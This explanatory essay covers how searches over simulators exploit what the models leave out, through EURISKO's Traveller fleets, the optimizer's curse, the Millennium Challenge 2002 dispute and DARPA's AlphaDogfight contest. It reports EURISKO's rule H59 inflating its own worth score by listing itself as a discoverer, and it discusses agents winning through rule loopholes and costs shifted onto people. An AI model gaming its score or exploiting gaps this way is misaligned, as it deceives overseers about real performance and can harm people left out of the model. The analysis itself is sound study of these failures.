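# When agents exploit what a simulator leaves out

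## What simulators leave out, and how search finds it

A simulator is a model for working out the consequences of an action without taking it in the real world. Some simulators are programs, such as the physics engines engineers use to test robots or the artificial markets economists use to test trading rules. Others are rulebooks for wargames. People use simulators because real-world trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Every simulator simplifies, so it leaves out some real drawbacks and constraints. This often does little harm when people compare a few plans they would have considered anyway. It matters much more when a program searches the simulator for the highest-scoring plan, because a plan can score well by relying on actions whose drawbacks the simulator leaves out.

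EURISKO is an early, well-documented case. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the program in 1976 to study how a machine might discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 and 1982 he won the United States tournament of Traveller, a space wargame, with fleets that EURISKO designed.

### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

The tournament event, Trillion Credit Squadron, gave each entrant an imaginary trillion credits to spend on warships. Lenat reports in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that the rules ran to over a hundred pages, each ship had about fifty parameters, and a fleet could have up to a hundred distinct ships. The battles involved few interesting decisions, so the outcome depended mainly on fleet design. Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

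Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as Agility, Armor and Meson Gun, along with a respectable starting fleet. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles between the altered version and earlier ones under the tournament rules, and compared winner with loser. It used the differences to write new design rules, which guided the next alterations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article that draws on an interview with Lenat, reports a total of about 10,000 simulated battles.

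Most human entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with light armour and one enormous gun. The game's own designers had also concluded that about twenty such ships was the optimum, using a linear programming model of the rules (a standard method for finding the best mix under a budget). EURISKO started close to that design and moved steadily towards more and smaller ships, with thicker armour, less agility and large numbers of small missiles, ending with a fleet of 96. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum post by collins355 that preserves the list, gives 75 copies of a single 11,100-ton design built from a hollowed-out asteroid, which made a cheap hull.

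In the typical battle Lenat describes, the twenty giants sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost about five of their own. After the second exchange EURISKO had 70 ships left and its opponent had 11. After the fourth it had 46 against 1, and the fifth ended the battle. EURISKO had lost some fifty ships by then, but the rules did not penalize Lenat for the losses. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing.

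The oddest ship in the fleet came from an accident in one simulated battle, when a lifeboat was the last survivor of a beaten side and nothing could hit it, round after round. EURISKO then made it a rule to include one tiny, extremely agile, purely defensive ship. A player who was losing could leave that ship alone in the front line, withdraw all the others, repair them and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent's fleet in the 1981 final also had heavy armour and few large weapons, so an ordinary fight might have been close, but he surrendered after Lenat explained the repair trick to him. The human designer of that second-place fleet had found a good part of the same gap in the rules, which matters when people credit the result to machine intelligence.

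The organisers then changed the rules. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and slowed the manoeuvre of swapping a damaged ship for one in reserve. According to Johnson, they announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. EURISKO's more general design rules still applied, and it produced a fleet that was the opposite of the old one, with most ships very fast and unarmoured. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made those much cheaper. The last opponent resigned without firing a shot when faced with one ship that had massive firepower and no defence. The organisers told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983, and he did not enter.

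People often say that EURISKO destroyed its own damaged ships to keep the fleet fast. Lenat's papers support this, with limits. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, mentions a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. He lists it among the loopholes that the changed rules opened, so it does not belong to the slow, armoured fleet of 1981. He does not record how many ships had this instruction or whether any of them carried it out in a tournament battle, and he leaves it out of the description of the 1982 fleet in his longer companion paper on EURISKO. Pete, a player in the forum discussion *Eurisko and TCS*, searched for the 1982 fleet list without finding it. Another player objected that the published rules had no provision for scuttling, and Pete guessed that a referee had allowed it on the day.

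Every morning Lenat read through the night's results, deleted design rules that he judged invalid and raised the standing of those he understood and liked. He therefore gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. He writes that the program found all the loopholes. When he edited its results, he did not try to remove designs for being unrealistic.

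### What the rulebook left out

The plainest omission is the lives of the crews. In *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 email discussion, Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed a fleet list that gives each of the 75 main ships a crew of 131 and 35 marines. If the fifty ships lost in a typical battle were all of this design, about 8,300 people were aboard them. The rules did count crew, but only as a component a ship needed to fight. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and the ship could still fight at full strength.

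The second large omission was endurance. After each battle the organisers restored the winner's fleet to its original state, replacing every lost ship, so a fleet never had to last through a campaign. EURISKO's ships saved weight by carrying much of their fuel in drop tanks, external tanks that a ship throws away. Kenneth Hagler, one of the players in the email discussion, pointed out that no ship in the fleet could make an interstellar jump without them. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat to a safe distance and wait about thirty days for the power plants to run out of fuel. Players in another forum thread, *What is a Safari Ship?*, proposed a tournament that would have tested endurance. Each fleet would have to travel to the next star system between rounds with whatever it had left, and a fleet that could not move would forfeit. The organisers chose a simpler fix and banned drop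 tanks for 1983.

Lenat's win was still fair, because every entrant had the same rulebook and the object was to win under it. Some players have disagreed. The tournament required a squadron "capable of jump-3", an interstellar jump of a certain length. One contributor to the discussion that Pete began argued that a fleet that could make the jump only once, using disposable tanks, violated the principle of this requirement, if not its letter. Another replied that the fleet could reach the battle and that no rule required it to leave afterwards. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a third forum thread, a player pointed out that a program has no access to the spirit of rules beyond what the rules define.

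A navy would be making a bad mistake if it took the same fleet as advice. Lenat himself thought little of what EURISKO found applied to real naval design, because most of it concerned the fine details of the rules. He also saw why the program had found it and most of the players had not. The human designers applied "analogues of rules that hold in real life", and so arrived at the kind of fleet that the game's makers expected. They used their knowledge of the world to fill gaps in the rulebook. EURISKO had no such knowledge, which helped it win the tournament.

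### Omissions, bugs and badly chosen goals

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a player, a program or a robot's controller. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical *reward* after them, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in total. EURISKO instead altered designs and wrote down rules of thumb, but it went through the same cycle of proposing something, simulating it, scoring it and keeping what scored well. An *agent-based model* simulates a market or a society as many interacting decision-makers. The missing piece in these models is often a reaction. For instance, simulated customers may keep buying even though real customers would stop.

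An *omission* is a real cost, constraint, reaction or affected person that the simulator does not represent. An *omission exploit* is a strategy whose advantage disappears, or becomes unacceptable, once the omission is taken into account. The *reality gap* is the difference between a strategy's performance in the simulator and its performance in the world.

A simulator can leave things out without being defective. Pilots can practise landings in a flight simulator that has no passengers, so engineers validate a simulator for a stated use. Whether an omission matters depends on the simulator's *intended realism*, the features of the world that its users mean it to represent, even if its rules don't enforce them. The dispute over drop tanks was about intended realism. EURISKO's fleet failed the jump requirement if it represented a navy's ability to move between stars, but passed if it was only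 a condition of entry.

Omission exploits are easy to confuse with two other faults that searches also find, and EURISKO supplies an example of each. The first is the software bug, where a program does not do what its makers intended. While experimenting with its own code, EURISKO put a quick test for identical objects in front of a slower, more general test of equality, and the code ran faster when it should not have. The cause was a small error in Interlisp-D, the underlying programming language, and the discovery led to an immediate fix. Comparing a program with its specification can reveal a bug of this kind. The Traveller rules, by contrast, worked as written when they let a fleet abandon its fuel tanks, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a fault.

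The second is a badly chosen goal. EURISKO gave its rules of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, and one of the first rules it wrote itself, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what was so good about H59 until they watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared. The problem was the measure of worth, which a rule could raise without discovering anything, rather than something missing from a model of the outside world. Lenat eventually moved part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

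One way to tell a bad goal from an omission is to ask whether the exploit would still work in a perfect simulator, with every atom and every person in it. H59's trick would still work, so the fault is in its goal. The stranded fleet would lose, so its success depended on an omission. The answer is less clear for the crews. In a perfect simulator, 8,300 people would die aboard the sunken ships and the fleet would still win the battle. The score would fall only if it counted deaths. But nobody could have written such a score accurately in the Traveller rules, because a sunk ship left no record of who had died. The goal is at fault when the model represents the people a plan harms and the score ignores them, but no goal written in the model's terms can protect people the model leaves out.

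This is why it helps to divide omission exploits by what happens when someone tries them outside the simulator. A *self-defeating exploit* fails, and the agent itself suffers the consequences. Examples include the fleet without fuel and a robot that falls over when it tries a gait learned in simulation. A *cost-shifting exploit* still benefits the agent, because others bear the harm that the simulator left out. An admiral who sacrificed crews the way EURISKO sacrificed ships might go on winning battles. Experience corrects self-defeating exploits much more readily, because the robot's owner quickly sees it fall over. Someone who benefits from a cost-shifting exploit sees the results that the simulator predicted, and has to learn about the harm from the people who suffer it, if they are able to complain.

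The American military has tried to use this kind of search. In 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme called Gamebreaker, which Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save* described at its start. Nine teams each chose two commercial strategy games. Each team was to build an AI that could upset the balance of the first game and then try it, unmodified, on the second. The programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped to use the algorithms afterwards to create imbalance in the Defense Department's own simulated wargames. John Breeden, who wrote the article, doubted that a general method existed, because he thought commercial games seldom have exploitable flaws and players soon find and counter the ones that exist. The Traveller tournaments are some evidence against his first point, since new rules opened new loopholes within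 a year. Moving from commercial games to military ones is a harder problem. An imbalance in a commercial game is just a fact about the game, but in a wargame that stands for a real war it could be either a real advantage over an enemy or a hole in the model, and the search alone does not show which.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A search does not need a large hole in the model to be misled. Small random errors are enough, provided that it compares many plans. Suppose a planner has $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has a true value $V_i$, and the simulator returns the score

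$$S_i = V_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the error. Suppose also that the errors average zero for every plan, so that the simulator favours none of them in advance. The planner takes the plan with the highest score; call it $a$. Let $b$ be the plan that is truly best. Then $S_a \ge S_b$, because the planner preferred $a$, and $V_a \le V_b$, because $b$ is best. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S_a - V_a \;\ge\; S_b - V_b = e_b.$$

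The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the simulator overstates the chosen plan's value, averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change which plan scores highest. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but picking the highest introduces a bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. A decision-maker should expect the chosen plan to fall short of its estimate on average, even when the analyst is careful and unbiased.

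The size of the effect is easiest to see in an extreme case. Let every plan be truly worth 0, and let the errors be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Whatever the planner picks is worth nothing, and on average it looks like this:

| Plans compared | Average score of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
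| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

A worthless plan chosen beforehand would reach a score of 3.9 only about once in twenty thousand tries, but the best of 10,000 worthless plans would typically score that high from noise alone. The best score keeps rising slowly as more plans are tried, reaching about 4.9 with a million, so a faster computer makes the overstatement worse. The table does not apply directly to EURISKO's 10,000 battles, because its fleets descended from one another and were far from independent.

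When plans do differ in value, search still helps. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors, the best-looking of 10,000 plans has an average score of about 5.4 and an average true value of about 2.7. The planner finds a very good plan but, on average, scores it at twice its true value. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each score with a prior estimate of what such plans are usually worth. Here that means halving every score, because value and error vary equally. The correction removes the disappointment on average, but it depends on knowing how large the errors are and on the errors having no pattern.

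An omitted cost has a pattern. Write $c_i$ for the cost that plan $i$ would incur in the world and that the simulator leaves out. The score becomes

$$S_i = V_i + c_i + e_i,$$

since a cost that the simulator does not charge shows up as extra value. Now let the planner run each plan $k$ times, with fresh dice or fresh random numbers each time, and average the scores. If the standard deviation of the random error is $\sigma$ in one run, it is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ in the average. A hundred runs cut it to a tenth, and in the extreme case above they would bring the best of 10,000 worthless plans down from 3.9 to about 0.4. The term $c_i$ stays exactly where it was, because the simulator leaves out the same cost in every run.

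Averaging more runs can even make the decision worse. Suppose a planner compares two plans using a simulator whose scores have random errors with standard deviation 1. The honest plan is truly worth 1, and the simulator omits nothing relevant to it. The exploit is truly worth 0, but the simulator omits a drawback worth 3, so its scores centre on 3. After one run of each plan, the exploit scores higher about 92 per cent of the time. After a hundred runs of each, the difference between the average scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the exploit almost always wins. The planner has then used a hundred times as much computation and is very confident in the wrong plan.

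Searches that build on their own earlier results have a further problem, which is that they can refine designs that exploit a gap in the simulator's rules. Such a design keeps winning, and so do its close variants, so the search can improve on it step by step. A design that won by a lucky roll will probably lose the next battle, and its variants don't benefit from that luck. EURISKO's lifeboat could have escaped once by chance, but it attracted attention because it survived round after round. A program that learns from its battles will treat that consistency as a sign of merit, even though it is evidence about the simulator. Lenat made the same point about discovery in general, observing that a program that experiments in a Newtonian simulator can rediscover Newton's laws, perhaps in a new form, but will never arrive at relativity, because the simulator doesn't include relativistic effects.

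Researchers who train robots in simulation have met the optimizer's curse under another name. Fabio Muratore and colleagues call it *simulation optimization bias*. Their setting is a simulator with uncertain physical parameters, such as the mass of an arm or the friction of a floor. The engineer draws $n$ sets of parameters $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ from a plausible range and trains the policy $\pi$ that does best on average across them. If $J(\pi, \xi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\xi$, then

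$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right].$$

The left side is the score the engineer can expect to see after training, and the right side is the best average any policy could achieve over the whole range. The left side is larger because training fits the policy to the particular parameters drawn, so it scores better on them than it would across the whole range. This bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so the engineer can reduce it by training on more variations of the simulator.

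That remedy works for parameters that somebody thought to vary. The right-hand side of the inequality is an average over simulators, and if they all leave out the same penalty, the policy can exploit the omission no matter how many simulators the engineer samples. Replaying the 1981 tournament a thousand times with different dice would not have revealed the problem with EURISKO's drop tanks, because the organisers would have given the winner a complete fleet with full tanks after every battle.

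## Millennium Challenge 2002: a surprise attack and a disputed simulation

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a war game that the United States military ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, partly with live troops and partly in computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side. Early in the game he attacked first and, in the simulation, sank much of an American fleet within minutes. The organisers restored the ships and continued the game. People have argued ever since about whether he had found a weakness in the Navy or in the simulation. There was much less doubt about EURISKO's fleet, because anyone could read the Traveller rules and see what they left out. The Millennium Challenge simulator, by contrast, combined separate pieces of military software, and part of the record stayed secret for two decades.

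### The exercise and the opening strike

Congress ordered the exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command, which worked on how the services fight together, ran it. It cost $250 million, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews with most of the senior officials. The main purpose was to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and faster decisions would let American forces finish in weeks what used to take months. The scenario was set in 2007. An American team of 350 people, called Blue, faced a team of 90, called Red, who played the forces of a rogue commander in a Gulf state much like Iran or Iraq.

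No single program covered the whole war, so the organisers joined 42 existing ones into a *federation*, a set of separate simulators that exchange data while they run. One program might simulate a missile's flight while another tracks its target ship. The services had built these programs for their own purposes, and a federation can go wrong where the programs' assumptions conflict, even if each program works well alone.

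Van Riper (2002) wrote his own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, before the exercise ended. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. In the report, Van Riper explains why he struck first. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, Blue had sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, and Blue warships were already in the Gulf. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning, a second group of amphibious ships, which carry landing troops, came through the straits.

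Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. By Zenko's count, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper told him that the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes". The case for a real weakness rests mainly on the missiles. Zenko also describes swarms of speedboats packed with explosives, which many retellings treat as the main lesson, but in his own report Van Riper lists small boats among several unconventional weapons that had "minimal effects" in the exercise.

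The strike threatened the rest of the exercise. Paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing, and General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. He told the controllers to refloat the fleet. According to Van Riper, a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare had examined the hits and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. Van Riper says the controllers instead ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, after working backwards from the smallest fleet that Blue needed to continue.

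### Did the strike depend on the simulator?

Kernan gave the opposing account to reporters on 17 September 2002. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), contains two complaints about the simulation.

The live ships had to stay inside narrow training lanes near the coast to keep clear of commercial shipping. The federation matched the simulated fleet to the live one, so it moved ships that should have been over the horizon to positions within sight of Red's shore. Kernan said nobody had anticipated this, and that Van Riper attacked at about the time it happened. The Navy protested that it never fights this way.

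The other concerns the ships' defences. The Navy's model was based on open-ocean warfare, where there are few bystanders. When the operators put it in a busy Gulf, the simulated ships began firing on civilian aircraft and shipping. Real crews would not have done that, so the operators switched off that part of the model. This left the ships without some of the defences they would have had in a real attack.

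If these two faults account for the losses, the strike was an omission exploit, because its advantage would disappear once the ships had their normal distance and defences. This would be true even if Van Riper acted in good faith, just as EURISKO knew nothing about navies and still found a fleet that only worked in the rulebook. Van Riper writes that the organisers had removed his computer's connections to Blue's data and that filters hid Blue's true positions from his staff, and all the reasons he gives for attacking come from inside the scenario. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post, argues that he almost certainly took advantage of the artificial starting conditions.

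Kernan was in a good position to know about the faults, but he also had an exercise to defend. He did not claim to have established that the faults caused the defeat. When a reporter asked about the cruise missiles, he replied that he had not yet been able to assess what happened, and that the missing defences were "a possibility". Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment and took questions next, admitted that there were "modeling anomalies" but also said that Blue's new intelligence tool had failed. Cash could see both sides, so he knew that the attack was coming, and he wondered why Blue's staff did not. The staff had some evidence. Van Riper quotes a Blue intelligence summary from 15 July reporting that Red appeared to be training to hit a major American ship with surface-launched and air-launched weapons at nearly the same time.

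Van Riper's report contains something close to a test of the artefact explanation. After the strike, technicians found that an unnoticed fault in the federation had prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert then rechecked the results and removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This favoured Blue, since real defences would have missed some of those missiles, but it saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

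This is the best evidence that the strike was more than an artefact, but it covers only one fault. The expert did not move the ships back over the horizon, nor did he restore any defences against missiles fired from land or from other ships, and those missiles did most of the damage. Kernan's operators had deliberately switched off a model, whereas this fault had gone unnoticed, so the two are probably different. The accounts also differ on how much defence the fleet had. Zenko writes that the Aegis system, which tracks and intercepts incoming missiles, was quickly overwhelmed, which implies that it was running.

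Accounts of the 752-page official report don't settle the matter either. In Zenko's summary, Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to familiar American tactics. Naval Gazing favours the artefact explanation but concedes that the report doesn't give it as the cause of the fleet's loss. Other readers cite the report as evidence of faults in the ships' defences and positions.

Part of the dispute is over whether the fleet's closeness to shore was meant to be realistic. A fleet in the Gulf cannot keep far away from every coast. An October 2002 analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that distances in the Strait of Hormuz are very short, which suits a surprise attack. A reporter asked Cash whether the exercise had been meant to test fighting in crowded coastal waters, and he said he didn't think so. However, the Navy ran its own experiment alongside the main one. Gallup,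 Schacher and Jensen (2003), in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report*, list coastal cruise missiles as one of the experiment's threats, and tactics against swarming small boats as one of its objectives. So at least the Navy's planners wanted to study fighting near a hostile shore, though not with a fleet in plain view of the beach because of a training lane on the American west coast.

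Gallup and colleagues note that simulation operators in the main exercise were expected to fight their ships as if in combat, so Blue could lose a ship because an operator handled it badly. Such a loss is weak evidence about the Navy's plans or equipment.

### Couriers and missile boats

Two other stories, if true, would make the strike look much less realistic. In one, Red's motorcycle couriers delivered messages as fast as radio because the simulation didn't account for their travel time. In the other, Red's boats carried missiles heavy enough to sink real boats of that kind.

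Neither story has a primary source. Naval Gazing attributes the claim about the boats to Stuart Slade, a naval analyst who also alleges that Van Riper invented forces he didn't have. The courier story appears in the comments under the post, where the blogger says that some sources claim it but that he doesn't know whether it is true. Kernan, who had good reason to mention such faults, described neither at his briefing.

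Van Riper describes using couriers for the most sensitive messages. Airfield towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights, and he told his commanders what to achieve and left the details to them. A strike planned in advance needs little communication on the day. Couriers matter more once a battle starts to change. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, a side relying on them should then react more slowly than an enemy with radios. If the simulation did leave out the couriers' travel time, Red would have gained more from the omission later in the exercise than in the opening minutes.

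The exercise controllers' intelligence staff used a computer model to work out what happened when Blue destroyed Red's communication centres. They wrongly assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper reports that they dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red actually passed its orders.

### What the simulation left out in Blue's favour

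The organisers asked Red to document every capability it wanted and limited it to what its country could plausibly have in 2007. They were less strict with Blue, which received an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007. The clearest example is a ship-launched interceptor for shooting down ballistic missiles. The first 50 were not due until 2008, and Van Riper calculates that Blue fired 67 more than would have existed even if those 50 had arrived a year early. He advised his readers to draw no conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence.

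Van Riper had seen this before, in an exercise the previous year. Zenko writes that the controllers told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. The organisers had left the difficulty of searching out of the simulation's rules, so nobody had to exploit the omission.

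After the fleet's return, the controllers stepped in more and more often. Van Riper recorded several of their rulings, along with the reasons they gave:

| Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|
| Terrorists allied with Red may not shoot down an airliner working for Blue's military | A computer was processing Blue's deployment, and the run could not stop or change |
| Red may not use sarin, a nerve agent | It did not fit the enemy commander's character; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
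| Red's troops on two of four disputed islands must surrender | Blue lacked the strength to attack all four |

Only the point about the enemy commander's character concerns the war the exercise was supposed to represent. Van Riper disputed that point too, because the profile he was working from clearly allowed the use of chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

Kernan later gave a better argument against the sarin attack. A real force that met a contaminated landing area would land somewhere else or wait for the agent to disperse. His troops could do neither, because they had 36 hours and a fixed set of American training grounds. He thought Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to act. An attack timed for that moment would have exploited the exercise's schedule, and an umpire could reasonably refuse it. The ban on shooting at Blue's C-130 transports and V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft can be defended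 similarly, because a real commander would first have taken as long as necessary to destroy the air defences. But after such a ruling, the landing is no longer evidence that the transports would have survived.

The controllers also told Red to leave air defences in the open where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper reproduces messages from 29 July listing batteries that were to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes an Air Force general as saying that stealth aircraft had broken through the enemy's air defences in the exercise. That success is hard to interpret because the controllers were arranging for some defenders to expose themselves.

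Kernan insisted in September that his command had not preconceived the outcome. But U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* concedes, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. An introductory passage in the report calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

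### The umpire's power to overrule

An umpire decides the outcome of moves in a war game and may overrule its written rules. The role goes back to Kriegsspiel, the war game that Prussian officers adopted in the 1820s. In its early, rigid form, the umpire rolled dice and looked up losses in tables. Many officers found this slow, and the tables could produce results that no experienced soldier would believe. In the 1870s, Julius von Verdy du Vernois and others promoted "free" Kriegsspiel, in which the umpire relied mainly on professional judgement.

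An umpire who is free to overrule the rulebook can fill gaps in a simulator as they appear. One at the Traveller tournament could have stranded EURISKO's fleet when it ran out of fuel, whatever the rules allowed. But this replaces the rules with the umpire's judgement, which can be swayed by concern for a career or for superiors. The standard example is Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, Japan lost several carriers in the game, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had made the plan. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle. The umpires may have been right to doubt the simulated attack, since it came from land-based bombers, which hit no carriers at Midway. Even so, cancelling the sinkings discarded the warning that the carriers were exposed.

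Kernan's decision to refloat the fleet was a reasonable way to use the remaining time, since resets are common in large exercises and thousands of people were waiting to train. He and Cash also took some account of the defeat. Cash recorded the failure of the intelligence tool, and Kernan declined to recommend it for use yet. The problem was the inference from "we must continue" to "it would not have happened", which doesn't follow. An umpire who calls a result unrealistic may be correctly identifying a fault in the model or getting rid of a result that nobody wanted, and may not know which.

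In principle, the organisers could have tested whether the strike's success depended on the disputed faults. They could have replayed it in simulation with the ships over the horizon, then with the defences working and able to recognise civilian traffic, and then with both corrections. Gallup and colleagues explain that this did not happen during the exercise because it ran as a single continuous game, with no chance to reset the conditions and repeat them. Kernan told reporters that simulation without live troops makes such repetition easy. A later section covers general tests for whether a plan depends on an omission.

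The umpires could also have held both sides to one standard, removing Blue's 67 surplus interceptors when correcting its faulty defences. If the fleet survived from its proper distance with its defences on, Kernan's explanation would be right. If most of it still sank, the Navy would have a problem that fixing the software could not solve. If it survived only when Blue's staff acted on the warning signs, the main finding would be about intelligence, which is roughly what Cash concluded.

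## AlphaDogfight: from simulated air combat to real aircraft

Air combat allows a better comparison between simulation and reality than Van Riper's strike, which nobody could repeat against real warships. DARPA held a dogfighting contest in simulation and later put AI software in control of a real fighter jet. The contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended on 20 August 2020. An agent built by Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It won mostly by flying straight at its opponents and shooting, which American training rules forbid.

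### The contest and its scoring

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA wanted to automate dogfighting in a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, and used the AlphaDogfight contest to attract developers and win pilots' respect. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator. Its core was JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. It ran much faster than real time, so agents could learn from many practice fights. Eight teams entered agents, which fought APL's own agents and then each other.

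The gun was much cruder than the flight model. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring along with the design of Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. The simulated gun fired no shells. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

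$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

A second of accurate aim from 1,000 feet away did twenty times as much damage as a second from 2,900 feet. The fight ended when one aircraft had no "health" left, when one dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, or after five minutes. Pope and colleagues mention no rule about collisions.

### How the agents learned to attack head on

The simulator rewarded an agent only for inflicting damage, which an untrained agent almost never does. Lockheed's team added smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, a method called reward shaping, and took advice from fighter pilots on what to reward. They trained three policies separately. One learned to settle behind the opponent, where pilots are taught to be. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction and learned to attack from all sides, including head on. A fourth policy chose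 among the three ten times a second. The finished agent, PHANG-MAN, had practised against thirty opponents and against itself. Some of its parts had taken a month to train.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour outside the spirit of the game. The head-on attacks could pass for an example, but the contest's own scoring favoured them too. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at $v$ feet per second. An agent that keeps its nose on the target all the way from 3,000 feet to 500 feet inflicts a total damage of

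$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - x}{2500}\,\frac{dx}{v} = \frac{1250}{v}.$$

If it breaks off at 800 feet, it inflicts damage of only $968/v$. The last 300 feet are 12 per cent of the distance but account for about 23 per cent of the damage.

This helps to explain the final, which Heron won 16–4. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away. Inside 800 feet, PHANG-MAN seemed to give up its attack and manoeuvre for a better position on the next pass. Heron's agent kept attacking, and usually finished the first exchange with a little health left when PHANG-MAN had none. When PHANG-MAN did survive that exchange, it generally gained the advantage.

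Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut made their agent too cautious. They had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting, so it learned to prepare for later exchanges that seldom came in the contest. They argue that the same caution could make it a good wingman where survival matters most.

The human pilot, call sign "Banger", was a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. According to DeMay and colleagues, Heron's agent beat him with quick kills at the merge, when two fighters pass each other. After four defeats he changed his approach. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) says he turned hard and descended to 13,000 feet, where the agent could not get its gun low enough to hit him. Within seconds it was behind him, and it shot him down from just inside 3,000 feet.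 So the agent could also win from behind, at least in this simulator. Lockheed's agent also beat the pilot 5–0, with shots from head on and from the side.

Other accounts also describe the close frontal attack as Heron's main tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in earlier fights against other AI agents, Heron's aircraft fired as it flew at its opponent and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. A rival team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) had learned from interviews with pilots that the way to win is to get behind the opponent and stay there. GTRI (2020) notes that Heron instead won by facing its opponents and shooting, a difficult tactic that pilots seldom use.

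### Training rules and the danger of a head-on pass

The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the training rulebook in force during the contest, normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in mock combat. It also requires a pilot to break off any gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose once the aircraft are less than 9,000 feet apart. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot in the contest would have broken this rule. The U.S. Navy has a similar ban for its student pilots, which it says is meant to prevent mid-air collisions.

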